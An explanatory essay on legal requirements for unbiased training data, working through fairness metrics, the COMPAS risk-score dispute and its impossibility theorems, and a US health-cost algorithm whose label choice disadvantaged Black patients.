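# Can the law require training data to be free of bias or to reflect chosen values?

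## What a law about training data can demand, and how bias is measured

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. To predict which applicants will default, a lender can feed its old loan files to a learning algorithm. Each file holds facts about a borrower and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model has to predict, here whether the borrower defaulted. The algorithm finds patterns that link facts to labels, and the resulting model applies them to new applicants. Flaws in the examples therefore tend to recur in the decisions, and several governments now regulate training data as well as the decisions.

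Existing rules make three different demands of training data. The first is that the data be accurate and representative, and the second is that they be free from prejudice. Both appear in a single article of the European Union's AI Act on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes credit scoring. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Developers must also look for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law" and mitigate them. The third demand, that data express chosen values, appears in a Chinese standard for generative AI, under which developers screen training text for content that violates "socialist core values".

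To check accuracy, an auditor compares the data with the world. To check for prejudice, the auditor also needs a view on which differences between groups are unjust. To check for chosen values, the auditor compares the data with whatever the government has written down, so even a true sentence can fail. Legislators nonetheless combine these demands. According to one sentence in the preamble to the AI Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page, high-quality data both makes a system perform as intended and keeps it from becoming a source of discrimination. But a system can perform as intended and still discriminate, as a lender's files show.

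### How bias enters a lender's files

The lender knows the outcome only for people who got a loan. Nobody knows whether the people it refused would have repaid, and more files of the same kind would not fill that gap. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to handle it. The lender can extrapolate from accepted applicants to refused ones, which may work badly if the two groups differ much, or it can assume that everyone it refused would have defaulted. If loan officers used to refuse nearly everyone from one district, the lender has almost no data to extrapolate from there, and assuming default would treat old refusals as evidence of bad credit.

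The choice of label can also introduce bias. To label a loan a "default", someone has to decide how late a payment must be and which debts count. Mitchell and colleagues describe credit records that cover only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities have historically relied more on informal lending, so a lender that took its labels from such records would understate how reliably their members repay. This is called label bias, which means that the recorded outcome measures the thing of interest differently for different groups. A later section describes one such error in a US health programme.

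Training data can also be accurate in every entry and still reflect past discrimination. Suppose the lender trains its model on its officers' past approvals and refusals instead of on repayment. If the officers were biased against one group, the files accurately record their decisions and the model learns to imitate them. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, warn that algorithms can in this way "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers". Training on repayment instead may not remove the bias. If the lender charged that group higher interest for years, more of the group will have defaulted because their loans cost more, and the data will accurately record those defaults.

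Deleting a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, from the training data does not remove bias, because other features, called proxies, carry information about it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose training data contain nothing about skin colour. The bank's model learns that people from one postcode tend to default, and that postcode correlates with racial origin.

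In an invented example, a lender has 500 past applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and its officers refused 10% of A and 60% of B. Nine in ten members of B live in the east of the city, and nine in ten members of A live in the west. Of the 500 applicants from the east, 450 belong to B and 50 to A, so the officers refused 270 + 5 = 275 of them, or 55%. In the west they refused 30 + 45 = 75 of 500, or 15%. If the lender deletes the column for group, a model that uses only the address, and refuses wherever refusal was the more common outcome, will turn down everyone in the east. It will therefore refuse 90% of B and 10% of A, a wider gap than the officers produced.

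Deleting the address as well does not solve the problem, because other features still allow a model to predict the protected one. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call these "redundant encodings" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A feature can also reveal little about group membership on average while one of its values reveals a lot. Sharma (2026), an employee of the lender Upstart, proposes a test in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that searches for the most revealing value, but leaves each organisation to decide how much a value may reveal. A lender also could not delete every proxy and stay in business. Income, credit score and debt all correlate with race, as *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) observes, and lenders routinely use them to predict repayment.

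In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the harm that these flaws do. They took seven datasets common in fairness research, including one of German credit records, and deliberately introduced flaws into the training portions. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's records, relabelled some of its favourable outcomes as unfavourable, and strengthened or weakened the proxies. Then they tested the models on unaltered data. Missing records did less harm than researchers usually assume, while wrong labels combined with proxies could do far more. The tests treated the unaltered data as correct, which is questionable because one of the seven datasets holds US recidivism records, and Ceccon and colleagues note that policing skews crime data. Still, the result is a problem for any law that relies mainly on making data representative.

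### Bias as error and bias as injustice

Statisticians use "bias" to mean a systematic departure from the truth, while in ordinary speech it usually means injustice. Mitchell and colleagues call the first statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, and the second societal bias, meaning objectionable social structures that show up in the data even when the data are accurate. For example, the files of a lender that overcharged group B may contain a great deal of societal bias but no statistical bias.

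The reverse happens too. US credit reports deliberately give a less complete account of the borrower by dropping a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. Mitchell and colleagues treat the rule as a moral decision about how to judge a person, which has little to do with accuracy.

So a lender could satisfy a strict accuracy requirement without reducing the injustice. Gallese and Falletti (2025), in *Dataset Assessment Tools for the AI Act Compliance of High-Risk AI Systems*, likewise argue that even after developers have "debiased" the data, the model may still reproduce inequalities built into the institutions that generated it. To require more than accuracy, someone has to say what the world ought to look like. That takes a philosophical theory, as *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) points out, and under that theory some differences between groups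 might be just.

### Measuring a model's decisions

An auditor can examine a model's decisions whatever the state of its training data. A lender's model either flags an applicant as a likely defaulter or does not, and the applicant either defaults or repays, so every case falls into one cell of a two-by-two table. The invented figures below show two such tables side by side, each covering 1,000 applicants from one group. They assume that every applicant received a loan during a trial period, because a lender that refuses the people it flags never learns whether they would have repaid.

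| | A: defaults | A: repays | B: defaults | B: repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 120 | 40 | 300 | 100 |
| Model does not flag | 80 | 760 | 200 | 400 |

A few divisions give the rates on which most of the debate turns.

| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: defaulters among all applicants | 200/1,000 = 20% | 500/1,000 = 50% |
| Flagged among all applicants | 160/1,000 = 16% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
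| False positive rate: flagged among those who repay | 40/800 = 5% | 100/500 = 20% |
| False negative rate: not flagged among those who default | 80/200 = 40% | 200/500 = 40% |
| Defaulters among those flagged | 120/160 = 75% | 300/400 = 75% |

A group fairness criterion is a rule that some such statistic must be equal across groups. **Demographic parity** requires the model to flag each group at the same rate:

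P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

At 16% against 40%, this model fails.

**Equalized odds**, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(flag | outcome, A) = P(flag | outcome, B), for both outcomes

The model misses the same share of defaulters in each group, but it is four times as likely to flag a reliable borrower from B as one from A, so it fails this test as well. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, under which people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. They count repayment as the positive outcome, which swaps the names of the two error rates and regularly causes confusion. In the table above, where default is the positive outcome, equal opportunity means equal false positive rates.

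**Predictive parity** requires that, among the people flagged, the share who default be the same in each group:

P(default | flag, A) = P(default | flag, B)

The model passes, at 75% in both.

**Calibration** applies to models that give a score. It requires that applicants with the same score default at the same rate in every group. This is stricter than predictive parity, which ignores the people the model does not flag. In the table, 80 of the 840 unflagged applicants from A default (about 10%), against 200 of the 600 from B (33%), so being unflagged implies a much lower risk for an applicant from A. The University of Toronto lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning* give an example that does satisfy calibration. In both groups, 10% of the offenders a tool classes as low-risk reoffend, and 80% of those it classes as high-risk do. But 60% of one group and 50% of the other are high-risk.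 If the tool flags everyone in the high-risk class, it wrongly flags 25% of the people in the first group who would not reoffend, and 18% of those in the second.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that equalized odds fits the viewpoint of the people being judged, since a reliable borrower wants the same chance as any other reliable borrower. Predictive parity fits the viewpoint of the lender, who knows only the prediction when deciding. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They add that it would rule out even a perfect model, which would flag 20% of A and 50% of B in the table.

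That second objection depends on the labels. If the gap in recorded defaults comes from mismeasurement, or is real but unjust, a "perfect" model reproduces it, and demographic parity looks more attractive. Equalized odds and predictive parity both rely on the recorded outcome. Suppose 100 of the 300 flagged defaulters in group B had in fact repaid but were wrongly recorded as defaulting. The actual false positive rate for B would then be 200 in 600, or 33%, but an audit using the recorded labels would still report 20%.

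A lender has to choose among these criteria because it cannot meet them all at once. When base rates differ between groups, a model that flags some people correctly and others incorrectly cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. The next section proves this using the COMPAS risk scores.

A further difficulty for laws about data is that these criteria describe what a model does. Of the rates in the table, an auditor could calculate only the base rate from the training data alone, because the others depend on whom the model flags. *It's complicated* (2025), a study of the AI Act's provisions on bias, concludes that the usual fairness metrics do not apply directly to input data, and that the Act does not clearly define methods for detecting or mitigating bias in that data.

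### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Its EU counterpart is direct discrimination.

In US law, disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. Its EU counterpart is indirect discrimination.

A lender that used ethnicity as an input would invite a claim of disparate treatment, while the rule that refused everyone in the east of the city would invite a claim of disparate impact. The distinction is less clear when a decision relies on a proxy for ethnicity. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) describes disparate treatment as the direct consideration of a forbidden characteristic, whereas Sharma also includes decisions based on proxies.

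In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator, removed disparate impact from its rules for lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the statute.

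A lender subject to both doctrines can find it hard to satisfy them together. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* calls this a paradox, because the lender must ignore the protected characteristic to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. The US Supreme Court faced a similar conflict in the case of the New Haven firefighters' exam. Cofone would alter the training data before the model learns from them, rather than block the characteristic or leave the data as they are. The lender still has to know or estimate each past applicant's ethnicity, at least to work out how much to alter the data.

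## The COMPAS risk scores: why fairness measures cannot all be met

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant or offender is to commit another crime. Northpointe, which renamed itself equivant in 2017, developed it, and many US states use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The software turns answers to a questionnaire about matters such as earlier arrests, work, housing and drug use into a score from 1 to 10. None of the questions is about race. In 2016 journalists accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants, and the company and three criminal justice researchers replied that the same data showed no such bias. A different fairness criterion supported each side, and researchers soon proved that the two criteria conflict.

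### ProPublica's study of Broward County

The news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain two years of COMPAS scores, covering 18,610 people, from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people assessed at that stage. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, with an error rate of 3.75% in a check of 400 cases. They counted people as having reoffended if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates.

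Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as flags, because Northpointe's guide for practitioners observes that supervision agencies take more interest in either than in a low score. It then compared the flags with what happened to the 7,214 people for whom it had two years of records. These are the counts for the Black and white defendants among them:

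| | Black: reoffended | Black: did not | White: reoffended | White: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Low score | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |

The same divisions as in the lender's table give the rates:

| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
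| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who reoffended, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

Longer criminal records explain only part of this gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, looked only at defendants who had not reoffended and found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7 times.

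### The reply from Northpointe and Flores

Northpointe argued that its scales are equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Its defence, still on the company's website as equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, relied on predictive parity, the last row of the table above. A flagged defendant had roughly a six in ten chance of reoffending, whatever their race.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants, using the standards by which psychologists check educational tests for bias. Those standards require calibration but allow one group to score higher on average. COMPAS was close to calibrated. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants reoffended, compared with 56% and 53% for medium scores and 75% and 73% for high scores. The tool also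 ranked people about equally well in both groups. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants.

Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, and that ProPublica had reduced its three levels to two. The first objection applies to Broward County's use of the tool at least as much as to ProPublica's study of it. The second is weaker than it seems, because Flores and colleagues moved the cut-off themselves and the gap between Black and white defendants remained. When they counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rate fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger ratio than before.

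Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported that ProPublica made a processing mistake when it built its two-year dataset. Such a mistake could change the figures in the tables, but it does not settle which side chose the right measure.

### Why both findings were true at once

Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's finding follows from Northpointe's. The proof needs only the two-by-two table. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates.

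1. In this group, pN people have the outcome. The model catches all but a share FNR of them, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which makes pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome. N cancels, which leaves:

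FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the second and third factors are the same for both. The first factor is the odds of the outcome, which rise with the base rate, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. In Broward County, the odds were about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants.

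An invented example shows the size of the effect. Groups X and Y have 1,000 members each, of whom 50% reoffend in X and 30% in Y. In both groups, the model misses 30% of reoffenders, and 70% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Missed | 150 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 350 | 610 |
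| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |

A law-abiding member of X is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a law-abiding member of Y. **All 2,000 records in this example are correct**, and neither group is missing from the data. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, because doubling every number in the table leaves the rates unchanged. Developers could therefore satisfy a law that required accurate and representative data, but the model would still fail equalized odds.

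Cleaning the data matters when the records are wrong. For instance, if police catch offenders from one group more often, arrests are a doubtful measure of crime, an example of label bias. Correcting such errors can shrink or widen the gap between recorded base rates, but it removes the conflict between fairness measures only if the true rates are equal.

### What a developer can give up

A developer can still choose which equality to give up. Chouldechova describes three ways to do this, and the model for X and Y already uses one of them by keeping PPV and the false negative rate equal and letting the false positive rates differ.

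Suppose the developer instead wants equal false positive rates while keeping the PPV at 70% in both groups. To lower X's false positive rate to 12.9%, the model would have to miss 350 of the 500 reoffenders in X, up from 150 now. Similarly, in the Broward data, if the PPV for Black defendants were set at the white level, their false negative rate would have to rise from 28% to around 70% for the false positive rates to match.

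The remaining choice is to equalise both error rates and let PPV differ. If both error rates were 30% in both groups, the model would wrongly flag 210 people in Y. Only half of the people it flagged in Y would reoffend, compared with 70% in X. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best choice in some cases, and notes that a developer can achieve it by using a different cut-off score for each group. In the United States, different cut-offs could lead to a claim of disparate treatment, the central issue in the New Haven firefighters' case.

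The formula has one exception that people debating COMPAS rarely mention. If PPV is 100% in both groups, the middle factor is zero, so both false positive rates are zero whatever the base rates. A model that flags only people who go on to reoffend can miss 30% of reoffenders in each group and still satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. Among the people it does not flag, however, a larger share would go on to reoffend in the group with the higher base rate.

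In *The impossibility of "fairness"*, Miconi (2017) extends the conflict to a third kind of measure, the number of people flagged for every person who has the outcome. In the Broward data, COMPAS flagged 58.8% of Black defendants, and 51.4% of all Black defendants reoffended, which is about 114 flags for every 100 reoffenders. It flagged 34.8% of white defendants, and 39.3% of all white defendants reoffended, or about 88 flags for every 100 reoffenders. By this measure, COMPAS was harsher on Black defendants.

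Miconi proves that when base rates differ and the model makes both kinds of error, equalising every measure in one of three sets means that at least one measure in each of the other two must differ. The sets are the two error rates, the shares of flagged and unflagged people who have the outcome, and the ratio of flags to outcomes. Single measures from different sets can still be equal, as PPV, the false negative rate and the ratio of flags to outcomes are for X and Y. A legislator can therefore combine measures, but only some combinations are possible.

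### The theorem for scores

COMPAS gives scores, and the cut-off between "flagged" and "not flagged" was ProPublica's. One might hope that the conflict comes from the cut-off and disappears when the score is a probability. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Besides meaning the same in both groups, each score must equal the actual frequency, so that 60% of people with a score of 0.6 have the outcome.
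- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions are the score equivalents of equal false negative and false positive rates. Under the theorem, a method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

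A short argument shows why. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate. Write a for the average score of those who reoffend and b for the average score of those who do not. Then pa + (1 − p)b = p, which rearranges to:

b = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)

Suppose reoffenders have an average score of 0.6 in both X and Y. Non-reoffenders must then average 0.40 in X, where 50% of people reoffend, but only 0.17 in Y, where 30% do. Both averages can be the same across the two groups only if every reoffender has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

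When base rates are equal, some method can always meet all three conditions, but a useful model can still fail to meet them. The simplest method that meets them gives everybody the same score, the base rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions conflict even when they only have to be met approximately. The smaller the permitted gaps, the closer the data must come to having equal base rates or allowing perfect prediction. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a state that banned risk software and asked judges to estimate the probabilities themselves would face the same conflict, though the conflict would be harder to measure.

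Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration is compatible with only one error constraint, such as equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates. To meet that constraint, the developer has to make the scores less accurate for the group that the model predicts better. Their method replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate, which keeps the scores calibrated. They also show that, unless someone finds a better predictor, no other calibrated method that meets the constraint makes fewer errors.

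Suppose, for example, that the scores for X improve, so that non-reoffenders there average 0.25 and reoffenders 0.75, while in Y the averages stay at 0.17 and 0.60. To raise the average for non-reoffenders in Y to 0.25, the developer would have to replace the scores of a randomly chosen 61% of people in Y with 0.30. Nobody in X would benefit. Reoffenders in Y would average 0.42, so the gap between reoffenders in the two groups would grow from 0.15 to 0.33. Pleiss and colleagues found the same pattern when they predicted incomes from a standard dataset, where equalising one kind of error between women and men widened the gap in the other.

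Even this method failed on the COMPAS data. White defendants who did not reoffend had lower average scores than their Black counterparts, and giving every white defendant the white base rate would not have raised that average enough to close the gap. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the most meaningful change would be to improve predictions for Black defendants, through more data or more informative features. If that is not possible, they suggest that a developer may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to seek a compromise between them.

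### Does fairness require all of these measures?

The theorems leave open whether a fair model has to meet every criterion. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) examines eleven criteria and argues that only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. The argument uses a case in which, Hedden thinks, nobody could complain of unfairness.

Everyone in a population receives a coin at random, marked with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. The predictor reads the mark, uses it as the score, and predicts heads whenever it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could do better. Room A happens to contain 12 coins marked 0.75 and 8 marked 0.125. Room B contains 10 marked 0.6 and 10 marked 0.4. If the coins land in proportion to their marks, these are the results:

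| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads, among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Every rate except the base rate differs between the rooms. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even, and it would be odd to call that unfair to the people in room B. The predictor satisfies only calibration, since a mark of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room.

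This is a strong argument against treating any gap in error rates as unfair in itself. It counts against Northpointe's favoured measure as well as ProPublica's, because predictive parity also fails in the rooms, at 75% against 60%. It does not count against the remaining measure, calibration, which Flores and colleagues tested.

Race also differs from a randomly assigned room, as Hedden acknowledges. It affects how and where people live and how institutions treat them, and so it affects the features that a model uses. Unequal error rates may still be evidence that something is wrong, for example that a model relies on proxies for race. The coin thought experiment shows that such gaps can arise without any unfairness, but it cannot show whether they did in Broward County.

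Calibration is also a weak requirement on its own. A tool that gave every Black defendant a score of 0.51 and every white defendant 0.39 would be almost perfectly calibrated on the Broward data, even though it scored people only by race. Hedden accepts that fairness probably requires more than calibration, perhaps including that a model ignore group membership, but these two requirements can also conflict. Suppose the coins have no marks, and every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. A predictor can then give calibrated scores only by using the room. Hedden would be inclined to keep calibration and let the predictor use group membership, which is the choice US law makes hardest.

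*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) is closer to ProPublica's view. It argues that the two measures serve different purposes. Predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, but fairness usually concerns what the judge should do, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John of assault but hold him liable if Bill sues for damages. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than ordering one to pay.

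How a tool trades false positives against false negatives matters if one does more harm than the other, and Hellman proposes comparing the ratio between them across groups. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half of it for white defendants. COMPAS therefore tended to err towards caution with Black defendants and towards leniency with white ones. A result of Chouldechova's implies that if a flag added twelve months to a sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants.

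But correct data and an even-handed rule can also produce unequal ratios. In the example of X and Y, the ratio is 1 in X and 0.43 in Y, although flags are equally reliable in both groups and the model misses the same share of reoffenders. In the coin rooms, the ratios are 3 and 1. Hellman claims only that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice, not that they are unfair in themselves. This claim is more modest than ProPublica's and is compatible with Hedden's argument.

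Hellman and Hedden disagree more about what calibration is for. Hedden holds that if the same score means different things for two groups, the model treats people differently because of their group. Hellman replies that whether this wrongs a group depends on the direction of the error. For example, a test that is less accurate for men because it gives some of them better marks than they deserve does not obviously wrong men as a group. Hellman's case seems stronger where a score leads directly to detention, because a detained person has little reason to care whether the score was equally informative for everyone. Where a score only informs a decision, and the official may not know or consider a person's race, calibration is useful because the official can read the score in the same way for everyone, as Hellman recognises.

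Both would accept measures beyond adjusting the errors. Hedden suggests that the best response to an unjust result may be to change the background conditions of society or the way officials act on the predictions, and leave the predictions alone. Hellman wants more accurate tools, and would let them use race to decide which other features to rely on. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. Chouldechova's formula supports the general idea that greater accuracy would help, since false positive rates in both groups approach zero as PPV approaches 100%.

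### How much the conflict matters in practice

The theorems are about exact equality, which no regulator needs. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) show that a large set of models can satisfy several supposedly incompatible criteria if these are relaxed slightly. They conclude that fairness on multiple measures is "much more possible than was previously believed". Chouldechova's earlier analysis of the Broward data also suggested this. If PPV for Black and white defendants may differ by even five percentage points, the range of possible error rates becomes quite large.

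The COMPAS figures can illustrate a possible compromise. Across all defendants in ProPublica's table, the false positive rate was 32% and the false negative rate was 37%. If a revised tool had those error rates for both Black and white defendants, and the base rates stayed the same, 67% of flagged Black defendants and 56% of flagged white defendants would reoffend. The gaps of about 20 points in each error rate would disappear, but the gap in PPV would grow from 4 points to 11. Many people would call that an improvement. Northpointe could fairly answer that a flag would be less reliable for white defendants than before, and a flagged white defendant might ask why the court had accepted that.

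This does not contradict the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues on approximate fairness, which describes what happens as the permitted gaps approach zero. The room for approximate equality depends on how far apart the base rates are, how accurate the model is and how large a gap the regulator will accept. Base rates of 51% and 39% leave a fair amount of room. With base rates of 50% and 10%, equal error rates of 30% would give a PPV of 70% in one group and 21% in the other, which few people would call nearly equal. A law that requires approximate equality therefore has to state how large a gap it allows, and on which measures.

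More recent work examines how far several fairness measures can be met together. Hsu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, try to bring a model as close as possible to demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at the same time. *Maximal combinations of fairness definitions* (2025) argues that enforcing only one definition at a time, as developers often have, limits how complex a requirement they can impose. It proposes a "Possibility Theorem" that would identify which definitions are compatible. The theorem could help a legislator who wants several protections at once, but the legislator would still have to decide which compatible set to require.

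Some researchers doubt that the choice among measures deserves so much attention. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. On this view, the definitions no longer contradict each other once profits are maximised. Kasy proposes studying how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. A lender could maximise its profits, and so be unbiased in this sense, while its decisions left a disadvantaged group much worse off.

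Narayanan (2025), a co-author of a well-known textbook on fairness in machine learning, goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, published in a 2026 collection. Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people for crimes they might commit would still be controversial, and defendants would still find the scores hard to understand or challenge. A tool can also pass an audit for bias without predicting anything useful. Narayanan describes video software for assessing job applicants that gave much higher scores to the same recording when testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

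The measures are still useful despite these objections. Narayanan thinks unequal error rates may reveal a discriminatory system, but should never be treated as a constraint that developers must satisfy. A regulator could therefore require developers to report every rate in the tables above for each group and explain the differences. No theorem rules this out, because developers can report a gap without closing it. But someone would have to judge whether each explanation was good enough, so developers could not know in advance whether their models were lawful.

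## A US health programme: bias removed by predicting a different outcome

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute used the same label, a new arrest, and disagreed about which fairness measure to apply. In a US health programme, the label was the problem, and changing it removed most of the bias.

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so software ranks patients to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, and the US senator Ron Wyden (2024) named its developer as Optum,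 a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

### A score that predicted cost

The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the following year. The aim was to find people with high future health needs. Obermeyer (2024) later told a US Senate committee that no dataset has a variable with that name. Cost looked like a reasonable substitute because sicker people generally receive more treatment.

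The researchers obtained scores, bills, diagnoses and laboratory results for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically put them forward for the programme. It asked doctors to consider patients who scored above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score. The tool was well calibrated for cost, since Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the tool was badly calibrated for illness, since Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension,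 kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among white patients with the same score.

Both findings hold because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that socioeconomic status and access to insurance play a central part in racial differences in health spending. But everyone in the hospital study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap there. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, childcare and inflexible jobs, as well as discrimination by doctors and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

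Predicting spending more accurately would not have helped. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each illness of a white patient and $1,500 on each illness of a Black patient. A tool that predicts spending perfectly will give the same score, $6,000, to a white patient with three illnesses and a Black patient with four. The spending records can all be correct, so a law that required only accurate and representative data would not prevent this problem either.

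After the study appeared, two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group. According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not" and told the company to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it. Government Technology reported the company's reply that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study had confirmed that the model predicted cost well. Northpointe had defended COMPAS in much the same way, but in the health case the researchers had a second outcome to check the scores against.

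### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same method and left out race, but each predicted a different outcome: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
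|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients, as the top group's share of costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%. Saving money was one of the programme's aims, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes do not reduce costs overall and mainly work by preventing sudden deterioration, which makes illness the more natural thing to predict.

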